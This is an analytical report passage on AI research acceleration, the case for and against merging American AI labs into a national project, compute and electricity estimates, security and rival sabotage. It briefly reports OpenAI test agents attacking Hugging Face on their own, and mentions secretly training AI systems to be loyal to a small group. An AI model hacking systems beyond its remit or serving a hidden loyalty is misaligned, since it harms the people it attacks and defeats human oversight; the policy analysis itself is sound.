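The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In most industries it is well below one, because the easy discoveries come first. The product after it is the feedback through AI. If the sum is below one, progress slows unless companies keep adding staff and chips. If it is exactly one, progress continues at a steady rate.

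Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would pass this threshold if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, so the feedback is not yet strong enough, but they find it has been getting stronger.

This is consistent with METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed. If each point makes research 9% more productive, the feedback has about 60% of the strength needed to sustain an acceleration. It can still make progress considerably faster, because an initial gain leads to a further gain 60% as large, then one 36% as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. The total rises steeply near the threshold, and would be five times the original gain if each point made research 12% more productive.

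These numbers are not precise enough to show how close the threshold is. In a July piece for METR (2026), two people who co-wrote the paper called the estimates very loose and a first draft, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The feedback could stop getting stronger for several reasons, including shortages of data, human judgement or computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, an AI with thousands of good ideas will have to wait for chips to test them, and the lab with the most chips would have an advantage over the lab with the best AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, so neither would easily get far ahead of the other. METR saw no evidence of an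 important bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this conclusion.

AI might also get much better at research on algorithms without improving as much at other work. A company could then be far ahead on AI research benchmarks while its advantage in business or military uses stayed small.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

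The published indexes mostly compare models that companies have released. METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration came from three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the earliest of them in July, so when METR reported, it had spent at least three months using a model that outsiders could not buy. That is about twice the typical stay at the top of Epoch's index.

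In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at its old speed. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out that explanation. Internal models also make Anthropic's lead harder to measure. The company might be further ahead than its products suggest, but OpenAI and Google may have unreleased models too.

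When a company sells its best model, its rivals' engineers can use it to speed up their own research. Keeping the model private prevents this, but the company loses revenue and may lose customers to a competitor with a better product, so it would need a lot of money to do this for long. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. With no revenue, this would last a little over a year if its compute bill continued to grow fourfold a year from about $40 billion. A company could therefore afford to hold back its best model for a time, especially if it kept selling older ones.

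Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. That risk gives every leading lab a reason to try. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that AI could improve faster than the company can make it safe. A cautious lab in the lead might then have to slow down and let others catch up.

Companies are also becoming more secretive about their methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that explaining what was driving the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, rivals don't yet know everything Anthropic has learned. But staff still move between companies, and what one lab discovered through ordinary research, another may soon discover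 too.

### Electricity as a precedent

Electricity is a precedent for governments leaving a powerful technology like AI to private companies. It was essential to twentieth-century warfare because factories needed it to make tanks, aircraft and ammunition, but private inventors and companies developed it and spread it across many countries. Governments bought it and often regulated it, and some later nationalised the power companies, but no country tried to keep electricity to itself through a secret project.

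If AI turns out to be a general input, like electricity, that becomes a weapon only when someone combines it with other equipment, data and expertise, a government could protect those and leave the models to the market. Armed forces usually rely on an open industrial base and protect only the last few steps. Every stage of making a modern bomber depends on electricity, but countries did not need to keep electricity secret to stay ahead in weapons, because a rival still can't build a bomber without the designs and the engineers.

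Electricity also shows that a market can have a single supplier without capability being concentrated in one place. Building several sets of power lines along the same street was too expensive, so most towns had one electricity company. But each town could have its own, and customers everywhere used the same technology. One dominant AI company would be more serious, because a single developer can serve the whole world from its data centres and decide who gets access.

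The comparison is weaker if a finished model can do most of a military task by itself. Small teams can sometimes build, within months, the software that turns a model into a useful product, which leaves few later steps to protect. A government would then have to guard the model and the chips used to train it.

AI also differs from electricity in its effect on research. Electricity helped engineers in general, but owning the best power station did not make one company's engineers several times faster at designing the next. METR's findings suggest that AI may be starting to give the companies that build it a speedup of this kind. A developer that sells access to its best model is still fairly similar to a power company, but one that keeps the model to speed up its own research has an advantage that no power company had.

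## An estimate of what pooling American computing power would add

If the US government pooled the leading AI companies' chips, it could train a larger model than any one company could. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate how much larger in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI. They imagine that the government starts a project, takes over private AI resources, and spends about as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak.

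The main estimate, made in July 2025, is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times as much computing as xAI used for Grok 3, the largest known run at the time, and about 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The estimate assumes that the money and political support exist and is based mainly on physical limits.

### From a budget to a training run

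Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Spending on Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume the government spends the larger sum every year for three years, and multiply it by the following terms.

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | 0.8% of American GDP |
| Three years of purchases | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | A dollar buys 30% more computing power each year |
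| Hardware share | 0.8 | The other 20% goes on costs other than hardware |
| Speed per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second | An Nvidia H100 chip using 16-bit numbers |
| Lower precision | 2 | Chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers |
| Length of the run | 8.64 million seconds | 100 days |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | Training achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed |

The first three terms give the equivalent of $779 billion of hardware at 2025 prices. That hardware would have a peak speed of 3.4 × 10²² operations a second, and running it at 40% of that speed for 100 days would give 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Using the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would halve the estimate. The doubling for 8-bit numbers is optimistic if parts of the training need more precision.

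Berg and Ho reach a similar figure with a second method, based on what American companies were already likely to buy. Using Nvidia's revenue, they value the AI training hardware in the United States at about $99 billion and project further purchases averaging $230 billion a year. Together, the existing and projected hardware would amount to 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

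The second result looks too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 27 million H100s would perform 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ in that time would require about 65% utilisation. The headline figure still roughly holds, since 1.8 × 10²⁹ is close to 2 × 10²⁹.

The second route also shows that the gain would come mostly from combining chips that companies were already on course to buy with their own money. The government would add few chips of its own.

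### Is there enough electricity?

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than the 5.7 GW New York City uses on average. Power plants larger than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. But developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give a national project priority. It could also expand the data-centre sites planned at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, which would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. Berg and Ho conclude that chips would run short before electricity did.

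The 7.4 GW figure is probably much too low. Berg and Ho applied the 40% utilisation to the chips' power as well as their speed, but a chip that reaches 40% of its peak speed in training still draws most of its full power. Without that reduction, the project would need 18.5 GW. According to Epoch AI, one of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws 2,090 watts, including its share of the server equipment, and has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 GW, although chips sold in 2027 should be more efficient.

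If the project needed 18.5 GW, the planned gas plants would supply less than half of it. Expanding Abilene to that size would take about 10% of Texas's generating capacity, and expanding Homer City would take 29% of Pennsylvania's. A single site therefore looks much harder to power than Berg and Ho suggest. But companies would need similar amounts of electricity to run the same chips in separate places, so a project that trained one model across several sites could avoid much of the problem.

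### How much time a merger gains

Even if the government could not speed up the supply of electricity, Berg and Ho think combining existing resources would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute. They estimate that this would bring progress forward by about a year.

A simple rule connects the two numbers. Suppose that the largest lab's compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and that a merger multiplies it by *m* at once. Without the merger, the lab would reach the same level after *t* years, where

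*g*ᵗ = *m*, and therefore *t* = log *m* / log *g*

OpenAI's compute has recently grown about fourfold a year. If a merger multiplies it by 4.5, the project gains log 4.5 / log 4 = 1.08 years, or 13 months, which agrees with Berg and Ho. Gaining the two years they claim for the whole project would require a multiplier of 16, so the merger explains about half of the acceleration. The rest has to come from extra spending or from devoting a larger share of the chips to one run.

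If the largest lab's compute grows fourfold a year, each doubling of compute gains a project six months, so each additional six months takes more chips than the last. The same multiplier gains more time if private growth is slower: if the largest lab's compute only doubled every year, a project with 4.5 times as much would gain 26 months.

Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each lab used at the end of 2025 allow a better calculation of the multiplier. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and the five leading American labs, including OpenAI, had 6.13 million in total. Merging all five would therefore provide 3.5 times OpenAI's compute and gain about 11 months.

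Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. Epoch AI bases its estimate for OpenAI on the data-centre power that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives almost the same figure. The estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI had a reason to understate a competitor's computing power. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to guess how much of Google's hardware the lab uses, and thinks the share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Moving one lab's estimate at a time to either end of its 90% interval gives multipliers from 2.8 to 3.9, or gains of 9 to 12 months.

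A merger of five labs could multiply the largest lab's compute by five only if all of them were the same size. As one company pulls ahead, a merger increases its compute by a smaller proportion. If OpenAI and Anthropic came to use most of the world's AI chips in equal shares, merging them would only double the compute of either and gain six months. The more compute concentrates in a few companies without government action, the less a government could gain by pooling it.

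### Taking every American-owned chip

The government could go further and take the chips that cloud companies rent to other businesses and that Google and Meta use for advertising, search and social media. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%. The nationality of the other owners is less clear. If these shares apply to the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation at the end of 2025, American companies owned between 11.4 million and 15.2 million of them, depending on how many of the remaining chips had American owners.

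| What the project takes over | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Time gained at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.9 | 6 months |
| All five leading labs | 3.5 | 11 months |
| All American-owned AI chips | 6.5–8.7 | 16–19 months |

Taking every American-owned chip would gain only five to eight months more than merging the labs would, and it would disrupt many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. American companies also often build data centres abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, so the government's domestic legal powers might not be enough to take the chips there.

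The rule assumes that the project's compute would grow as quickly as the largest company's would have. If the project merged the five labs' compute but then only tripled it each year, while OpenAI alone would have continued to quadruple its own, the project's lead over what OpenAI would have had would disappear after 4.4 years. If the project only doubled its compute each year, the lead would last 1.8 years. A national project might well grow more slowly, because sales to customers help to pay for the companies' growth.

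### Companies now spend more than Apollo did

Private companies have already passed the spending level that Berg and Ho associated with a national project. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 capital spending that four companies forecast when they reported results in October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total of $720–740 billion is about three times Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget and six times their Manhattan-sized one. Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

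This total is worldwide and includes spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and Epoch AI notes that a large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes to retail infrastructure such as warehouses. But if only a third of the four companies' spending went to AI in the United States, that third would still match the Apollo-sized budget.

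Spending estimates are similarly high relative to the economy. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was 1.4% of GDP in 2025 and that forecasters expect roughly 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the American AI buildout will require an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms took. These forecasts could prove too high if companies cut their plans.

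A project's share of GDP measures how much of a country's economy goes into it. The historical programmes look much smaller if their costs are adjusted only for inflation. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* puts the whole cost of the Manhattan Project at about $36 billion in today's money, which Amazon would spend in six weeks at its third-quarter rate.

Companies have probably also passed 27 million H100-equivalents. The five largest owners had about 14 million at the end of 2025. If their holdings tripled in 2026, as the world's did in 2025, they reached 27 million by about August, more than a year before Berg and Ho's date. The comparison is inexact because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia chips in the United States, while the owners' total includes other chips and data centres abroad. No company can use all of these chips for one training run while others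 own most of them.

### What would a government still add?

New public money would now make much less difference than a merger. If the government added $244 billion a year to private spending of $730 billion, total spending would rise by a third, which would be worth about two and a half months once it produced a third more chips. If only half of the private spending counted as American AI investment, the increase would be two thirds, worth just over four months. Both figures assume that manufacturers could make the extra chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Berg and Ho recognise that a war over Taiwan might both prompt a national project and cut off its chip supply.

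Public money would matter more if private investors withdrew, because a government could keep construction going. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that they and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their results, and that Google's parent company plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the industry increasingly relies on leases, joint ventures and private credit, which let companies build more but increase the debt attached to data centres and make some obligations harder to see. Losing private funding would also increase the time gained by a merger. If OpenAI's compute would otherwise only double each year, merging the five labs would gain 22 months instead of 11.

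A government could also help with shortages that money alone doesn't solve. Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A national project could use a priority rating, like the Manhattan Project's AAA rating, to get chips, electrical equipment and grid connections before other buyers. But unless producers can make more, this only moves scarce supplies from one buyer to another. A government that wanted faster AI development without a merger might do better to speed up power plant construction for every company.

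### From more compute to better AI

An 11-month lead in compute gives a project a smaller lead in capability, because better algorithms also drive progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third or a tenth every year. If a lab's compute quadruples each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold. Multiplying the compute by 3.5 is then worth six months of progress (log 3.5 / log 12 = 0.5 years). If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, it is worth only four months.

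A merger might therefore gain four to six months of AI progress instead of 11. This could lengthen the American lead over China from about seven months to about a year if China did not respond or copy the results. The gain could be larger if the merged researchers shared secrets or used their extra compute to find better algorithms, but several other things could make it smaller.

Before a very large training run, developers train a series of smaller models to check that their methods still work at a greater scale. Berg and Ho think the need for such trials may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and work than expected. Going from Grok 3 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be a 500-fold jump. If engineers scaled up by at most a factor of ten each time, they would need two trial runs before the final one. With 100 days for each run and two months to study each trial, the whole process would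 take 14 months. A merger that multiplies compute by 3.5 could scale up in a single step, so this delay is a bigger problem for Berg and Ho's headline figure than for the merger.

A 100-day run finishing at the end of 2027 would also have to start in September, before the last of that year's chips arrived. Without a quarter of the project's third-year purchases, the run would be about a tenth smaller.

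Many of the labs' chips also serve customers. If all five labs used half of their compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, a merged project that continued to do so would still have 3.5 times OpenAI's research compute. Cutting off every customer would double the project's research compute, but it would lose the revenue, and the people cut off would include about a billion users of OpenAI's products.

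The headline estimate also depends on using all the chips for one training run. If a lab spends half of its compute on research and a tenth of that on final training runs, those runs use 5% of its total. A 100-day run on every chip would use 27% of a year's compute, more than five times as much. A single company could use all its chips this way without merging with anyone. Companies choose not to because they need chips to serve customers and to run experiments on how to train a better model.

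The labs also use different kinds of chips. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia's, Google DeepMind on Google's own, and Anthropic on a mixture of Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's. Engineers adapt their software to the hardware, so it would be hard to combine all the chips in one training run. If Google's and Meta's labs use the same mix of chips as their parent companies, the Nvidia chips in all five labs come to a little over twice OpenAI's total, a gain equal to about six or seven months of compute growth. The project could still use the other chips for experiments and serving customers.

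Competition for chips is already raising prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. Berg and Ho leave out how a government's purchases would affect prices. If those purchases raised chip prices by 30%, the Apollo-sized budget would pay for a run of 0.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁹. Pooling existing chips would avoid most of this cost, but the project would have to take over or renegotiate the labs' rental contracts.

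Berg and Ho also do not account for the time the merger would take. The project would have to choose its leaders, move software between data centres, settle what it owed investors and persuade researchers to stay. If this halved the pace of progress for a year, the project would lose six months, enough to cancel the whole gain in capability.

The loss of independent approaches is the hardest to measure. A merged project could preserve some of them by running several teams, as the Manhattan Project did. But if it divided its chips equally among three approaches, each would have only 17% more compute than OpenAI has now, a gain of less than two months. If it instead reserved a fifth of its chips for alternatives, the main approach would lose only about two of the 11 months that pooling would add, and the project would have something to fall back on if that approach failed.

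## The proposal for a single Western AGI project

Merging the five leading American labs might put them four to six months further ahead in capability, but only if rivals do not respond. Supporters of a single Western project expect a forceful response and think only a government could withstand it. Critics think the project itself would provoke much of that response.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

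The best-known case for such a project is Situational Awareness' *The Project*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024 as part of a series of essays. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI will soon lead to superintelligence, which will decide military power. A lead of a few months could settle a war.
2. China will make stealing it a top priority, and a start-up can't keep out a determined state. Good enough security would need the intelligence agencies, strict vetting and guarded data centres.
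3. A democracy can't leave such a weapon under the command of a company's chief executive.
4. Competing labs would rush through the most dangerous period, and regulation works too slowly to restrain them.
5. Once officials understand this, the government will therefore take charge and the leading labs will merge.

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting a single Western AGI project, though he also argues that no other arrangement is sane. He imagines a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily. He doesn't expect the army to employ the researchers. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies would sell civilian versions later, as Boeing built the 707 airliner with technology from its military bombers.

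The second and third premises are reasons for a government to protect and control the labs, but not to merge them. Aschenbrenner himself compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which are still competitors even though they build secret weapons that only governments may buy. The case for merging depends more on the fourth premise and on his wish to combine every available chip.

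### His forecasts and what has happened since

Aschenbrenner attached dates to his predictions, and some of them have now come due.

| Forecast | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2025 or 2026, AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year | Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier |
| Frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, alarm officials | OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
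| Around 2026 or 2027, Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | A commission that advises Congress recommended one in 2024 |
| By 2027 or 2028, developers train models on clusters costing over $100 billion, and AI starts to automate software engineering widely | Four companies expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, and AI already writes much of the leading labs' code |
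| Between late 2026 and 2028, the labs merge and Congress provides trillions of dollars | The labs are still separate, and private investors are paying for the data centres |
| An intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by 2030 | Not yet due |

So far, his forecasts about money and technology have been more accurate than his forecast about politics. It is too early to call the merger prediction wrong, because his predicted period runs until 2028 and he expected the government to act late and suddenly. He points out that in March 2020 Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP on it within weeks. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly, and the government's first uranium committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, after months of delay.

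But private funding has removed one reason for a merger. Aschenbrenner assumed that the buildout would need trillions from Congress, which would give the government control over what it paid for. Because private investors have paid instead, a government that wanted control would now have to take it from them.

### Could a government keep the project secure?

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies saw everything it did. Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no real lead to lose until the labs are secure.

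They toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers, who found an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Cheap additions to the building could block the simplest versions of this attack, but the supply chain is harder to fix. Most American electricity substations contain Chinese-made parts that could hide a means of sabotage. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers and keep running even when the servers are off. Moving production of these parts to the United States or its allies would take years.

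Readers can't check much of this evidence, because the interviewees are anonymous and Harris and Harris blacked out many of the technical details. But the Soviet spies at Los Alamos show that even a secret military project can leak, and a commercial lab is much easier to enter.

A government project would have its own security problems. Spreading the training over several sites is the easiest way to solve the electricity shortage, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between sites would be too vulnerable. A single site would be easier to guard but easier to attack, and its power use would make it impossible to hide. Many of the best researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals. Excluding them would deprive the project of talent, but including them would give Chinese intelligence more people to pressure, often through their families.

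Harris and Harris think the project would need more than guards and secure buildings, and would have to spy on and sabotage rival projects from the beginning. This would help protect the American lead, but it would also give China another reason to retaliate.

Harris and Harris are less enthusiastic about the government running the research. The Department of Energy seemed the most likely owner, but most of the energy and security specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that it could handle the day-to-day management of such a project. They would limit its role to general supervision, security, keeping the AI under control and protecting the chain of command. Private investors would keep funding the research in return for a share of the profits. A government could do much of this without merging the labs, and Harris and Harris want it to start securing the existing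 ones whether or not a national project follows.

### How a rival could erase the lead

The American lead over China is about seven months, and a merger that gained five months would extend it to about 12. The table shows how different responses could change that lead. The delays are illustrative assumptions.

| China's response | Result |
|---|---|
| It carries on as before | The United States leads by 12 months |
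| It merges its own labs and also gains five months | The United States leads by 7 months |
| It copies the project's methods and halves the gap | The United States leads by 6 months |
| It sabotages the project, causing a six-month delay | The United States leads by 6 months |
| It steals the finished model and needs two months to put it to use | The United States leads by 2 months |
| It steals a nearly finished model, needs two months longer than the Americans to complete it, and delays them by six months | China leads by 4 months |

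Harris and Harris report that several security specialists consider the last of these the most likely outcome if things continue as they are. In this scenario, China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, quietly disrupts the lab's work and gives the stolen model to its own companies to finish.

A faster project hardly lengthens the lead when a rival can steal the model. If China can always have a stolen copy working within two months, the American lead is two months whether the project would otherwise be seven months ahead or 12. Better security would then be worth more than extra chips, because delaying the stolen copy from two months to six would triple the lead.

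A Chinese merger could even shorten the American lead, since merging helps most when the labs are of similar size. If six equal Chinese labs merged, the combined lab would have six times as much compute as each had before. At the growth rates used earlier for American labs, this would gain China nearly nine months, while merging the five American labs would gain the US about six.

Imitation is harder to prevent than theft, because a follower can learn from any model the project sells. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that extra computing power may also bring smaller and smaller improvements at the frontier, which would make catching up easier than pulling ahead.

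They also question whether a modest lead would bring military dominance. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Military strength also depends on how many drones and other weapons a country can build, and better software may not raise that number quickly. They regard it as an open question whether AI can speed up its own development without hitting diminishing returns, which would make a larger lead more likely.

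### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. If China could spy on the project, it could keep up, and the United States would gain little. If it couldn't, it might attack before the project was finished. Improving the project's security might therefore make war more likely.

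They see only three ways to avoid this danger. First, China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. Second, the project might stay secret, but its size makes this unlikely. Third, China might believe it could win, but that would require a race so close that it left no time for safety.

A project that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that an advantage large enough to defeat every other army probably requires AI to improve extremely quickly, which leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

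This affects how the two governments should treat each other. People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows one country's payoffs in both dilemmas, using Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the prisoner's dilemma and Katzke and Futerman's for the trust dilemma.

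| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a country believes that its rival will hold back with probability *p*. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should hold back if

10*p* > 1 + *p*, and therefore *p* > 1/9

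Even an 11% chance that the rival will show restraint is then enough. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be perfect. But the result depends on the numbers, which are only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the country would need to be more than 50% confident that the rival would show restraint.

Their own example shows how a race could still start. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. The United States will then go ahead. To prevent this, an agreement would have to convince it that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

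Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. This has become less plausible since 2024, because companies now build data centres of that size for commercial use, and the models that write software for customers also speed up the labs' own research. An inspector might therefore struggle to tell which data centre belonged to a forbidden project. Harris and Harris add that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously, and that chips able to report how their owners use them are years away.

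The strongest reply to the Manhattan Trap is to reject the assumption that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage. A government might pool its labs to improve its cyber defences or strengthen its economy, without expecting to disarm its rivals. Those rivals would then have less reason to start a war, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But anyone who makes this reply concedes much of Aschenbrenner's case, since there is less need for an emergency project if it would not produce a decisive weapon.

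### Would rivals sabotage it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* and argue that a bid for AI dominance would fail because rivals would disable it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. A rival would start with espionage, then bribe insiders or hack the training process so that the finished model performed badly. If this failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling systems, bomb the data centres, or threaten something else the project's owner valued.

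They think the project couldn't be kept secure. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be hard to cool and harder to enlarge, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers, disloyal staff and sabotage by a rival during construction.

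If they are right, no project would gain a capability that nobody else could match. They want governments to keep this balance stable by agreeing in advance which actions would bring which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals verify that nobody is attempting a breakout.

Historical examples support this argument only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They also cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium enrichment equipment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A state might well hesitate to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country, especially if it wasn't sure that they were about to produce anything decisive.

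Gradual progress also makes it hard to know when to strike. A government could explain each new model as a small improvement on the last, so its rival might not see a clear reason to risk a war until it was too late. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but a project that noticed it could repair the damage and try to find out who was responsible. Harris and Harris want American security to be good enough to identify attackers, so that the threat of retaliation is credible.

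Barnett and Scher (2025) also argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that threats of sabotage keep the peace only if each side can see the other's projects and reach them. The projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not rival states. Such threats work better while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. If researchers found a way to train these systems with far fewer, a country might be able to hide its project.

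The deterrence argument also applies to private companies. China would have as much reason to fear superintelligence controlled by a company as by the American government, and Harris and Harris expect China to sabotage a successful lab in either case. Centralising would increase the danger mainly by announcing a national goal and putting more of the chips and researchers in one place.

### One project or several?

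Forethought compares a single project with several competing ones more systematically. It considers three main effects.

| | What one project changes | What could reverse or weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Western companies stop racing each other, and combined compute may extend the lead over China | China speeds up too, or bureaucracy slows the project |
| Theft of models | There are fewer systems to protect, and more money and government help to protect them | The project attracts earlier and more serious attacks, or the government secures several labs equally well |
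| Concentration of power | One project has more resources, fewer competitors and closer ties to the government | Good checks on the project limit its power, or power would have become concentrated anyway |

**Racing.** A faster American project could reduce the pressure to race, because a country with a bigger lead can slow down later and work on safety without falling behind. But if politicians justified the project by the need to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead. Replacing competing Western companies with one project might also do less good than it seems, because regulation could restrain the companies anyway and teams inside the project might still compete. Some competition also improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

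**Theft.** Suppose each of five labs has a 20% chance of losing its best model to a spy. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A single project with the same security would have only a 20% chance. It would lose this advantage if attackers targeted it so heavily that its risk rose above 67%. This calculation treats all five models as equally valuable, although stealing one from a lab that is behind would help a rival less. Forethought also notes that a very large project has more staff and buildings to protect.

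Better security would do most to stop theft by criminals and weaker states. China has some of the best spies and would have the strongest motive to steal the technology, so a single project might keep AI from spreading to many countries without lengthening the West's lead over China, the rival that matters most.

**Concentration of power.** Rival labs have the expertise to notice if another project misuses its systems, and a reason to say so. They also have to sell good models to keep their customers, which gives the rest of society access to advanced AI. A single project would remove both protections. It would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies. Forethought fears that a small group could use the best systems to seize power, either by keeping them for itself or by secretly training them to be loyal to it.

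Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from similar fears. He thinks the chief executive of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders offer better protection than a company's board. He also argues that nobody limits the government's control of nuclear weapons by giving private companies their own arsenals.

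That comparison assumes that the existing checks would still work. An army needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Harris and Harris warn that AI could do much of this work, leaving a political appointee with more power than any leader has ever had. They suggest borrowing from the rules for nuclear weapons, such as requiring several people to approve major decisions. They also want researchers to be able to report problems directly to the overseers. But they admit that such checks take time and that secrecy limits how many people can know enough to object.

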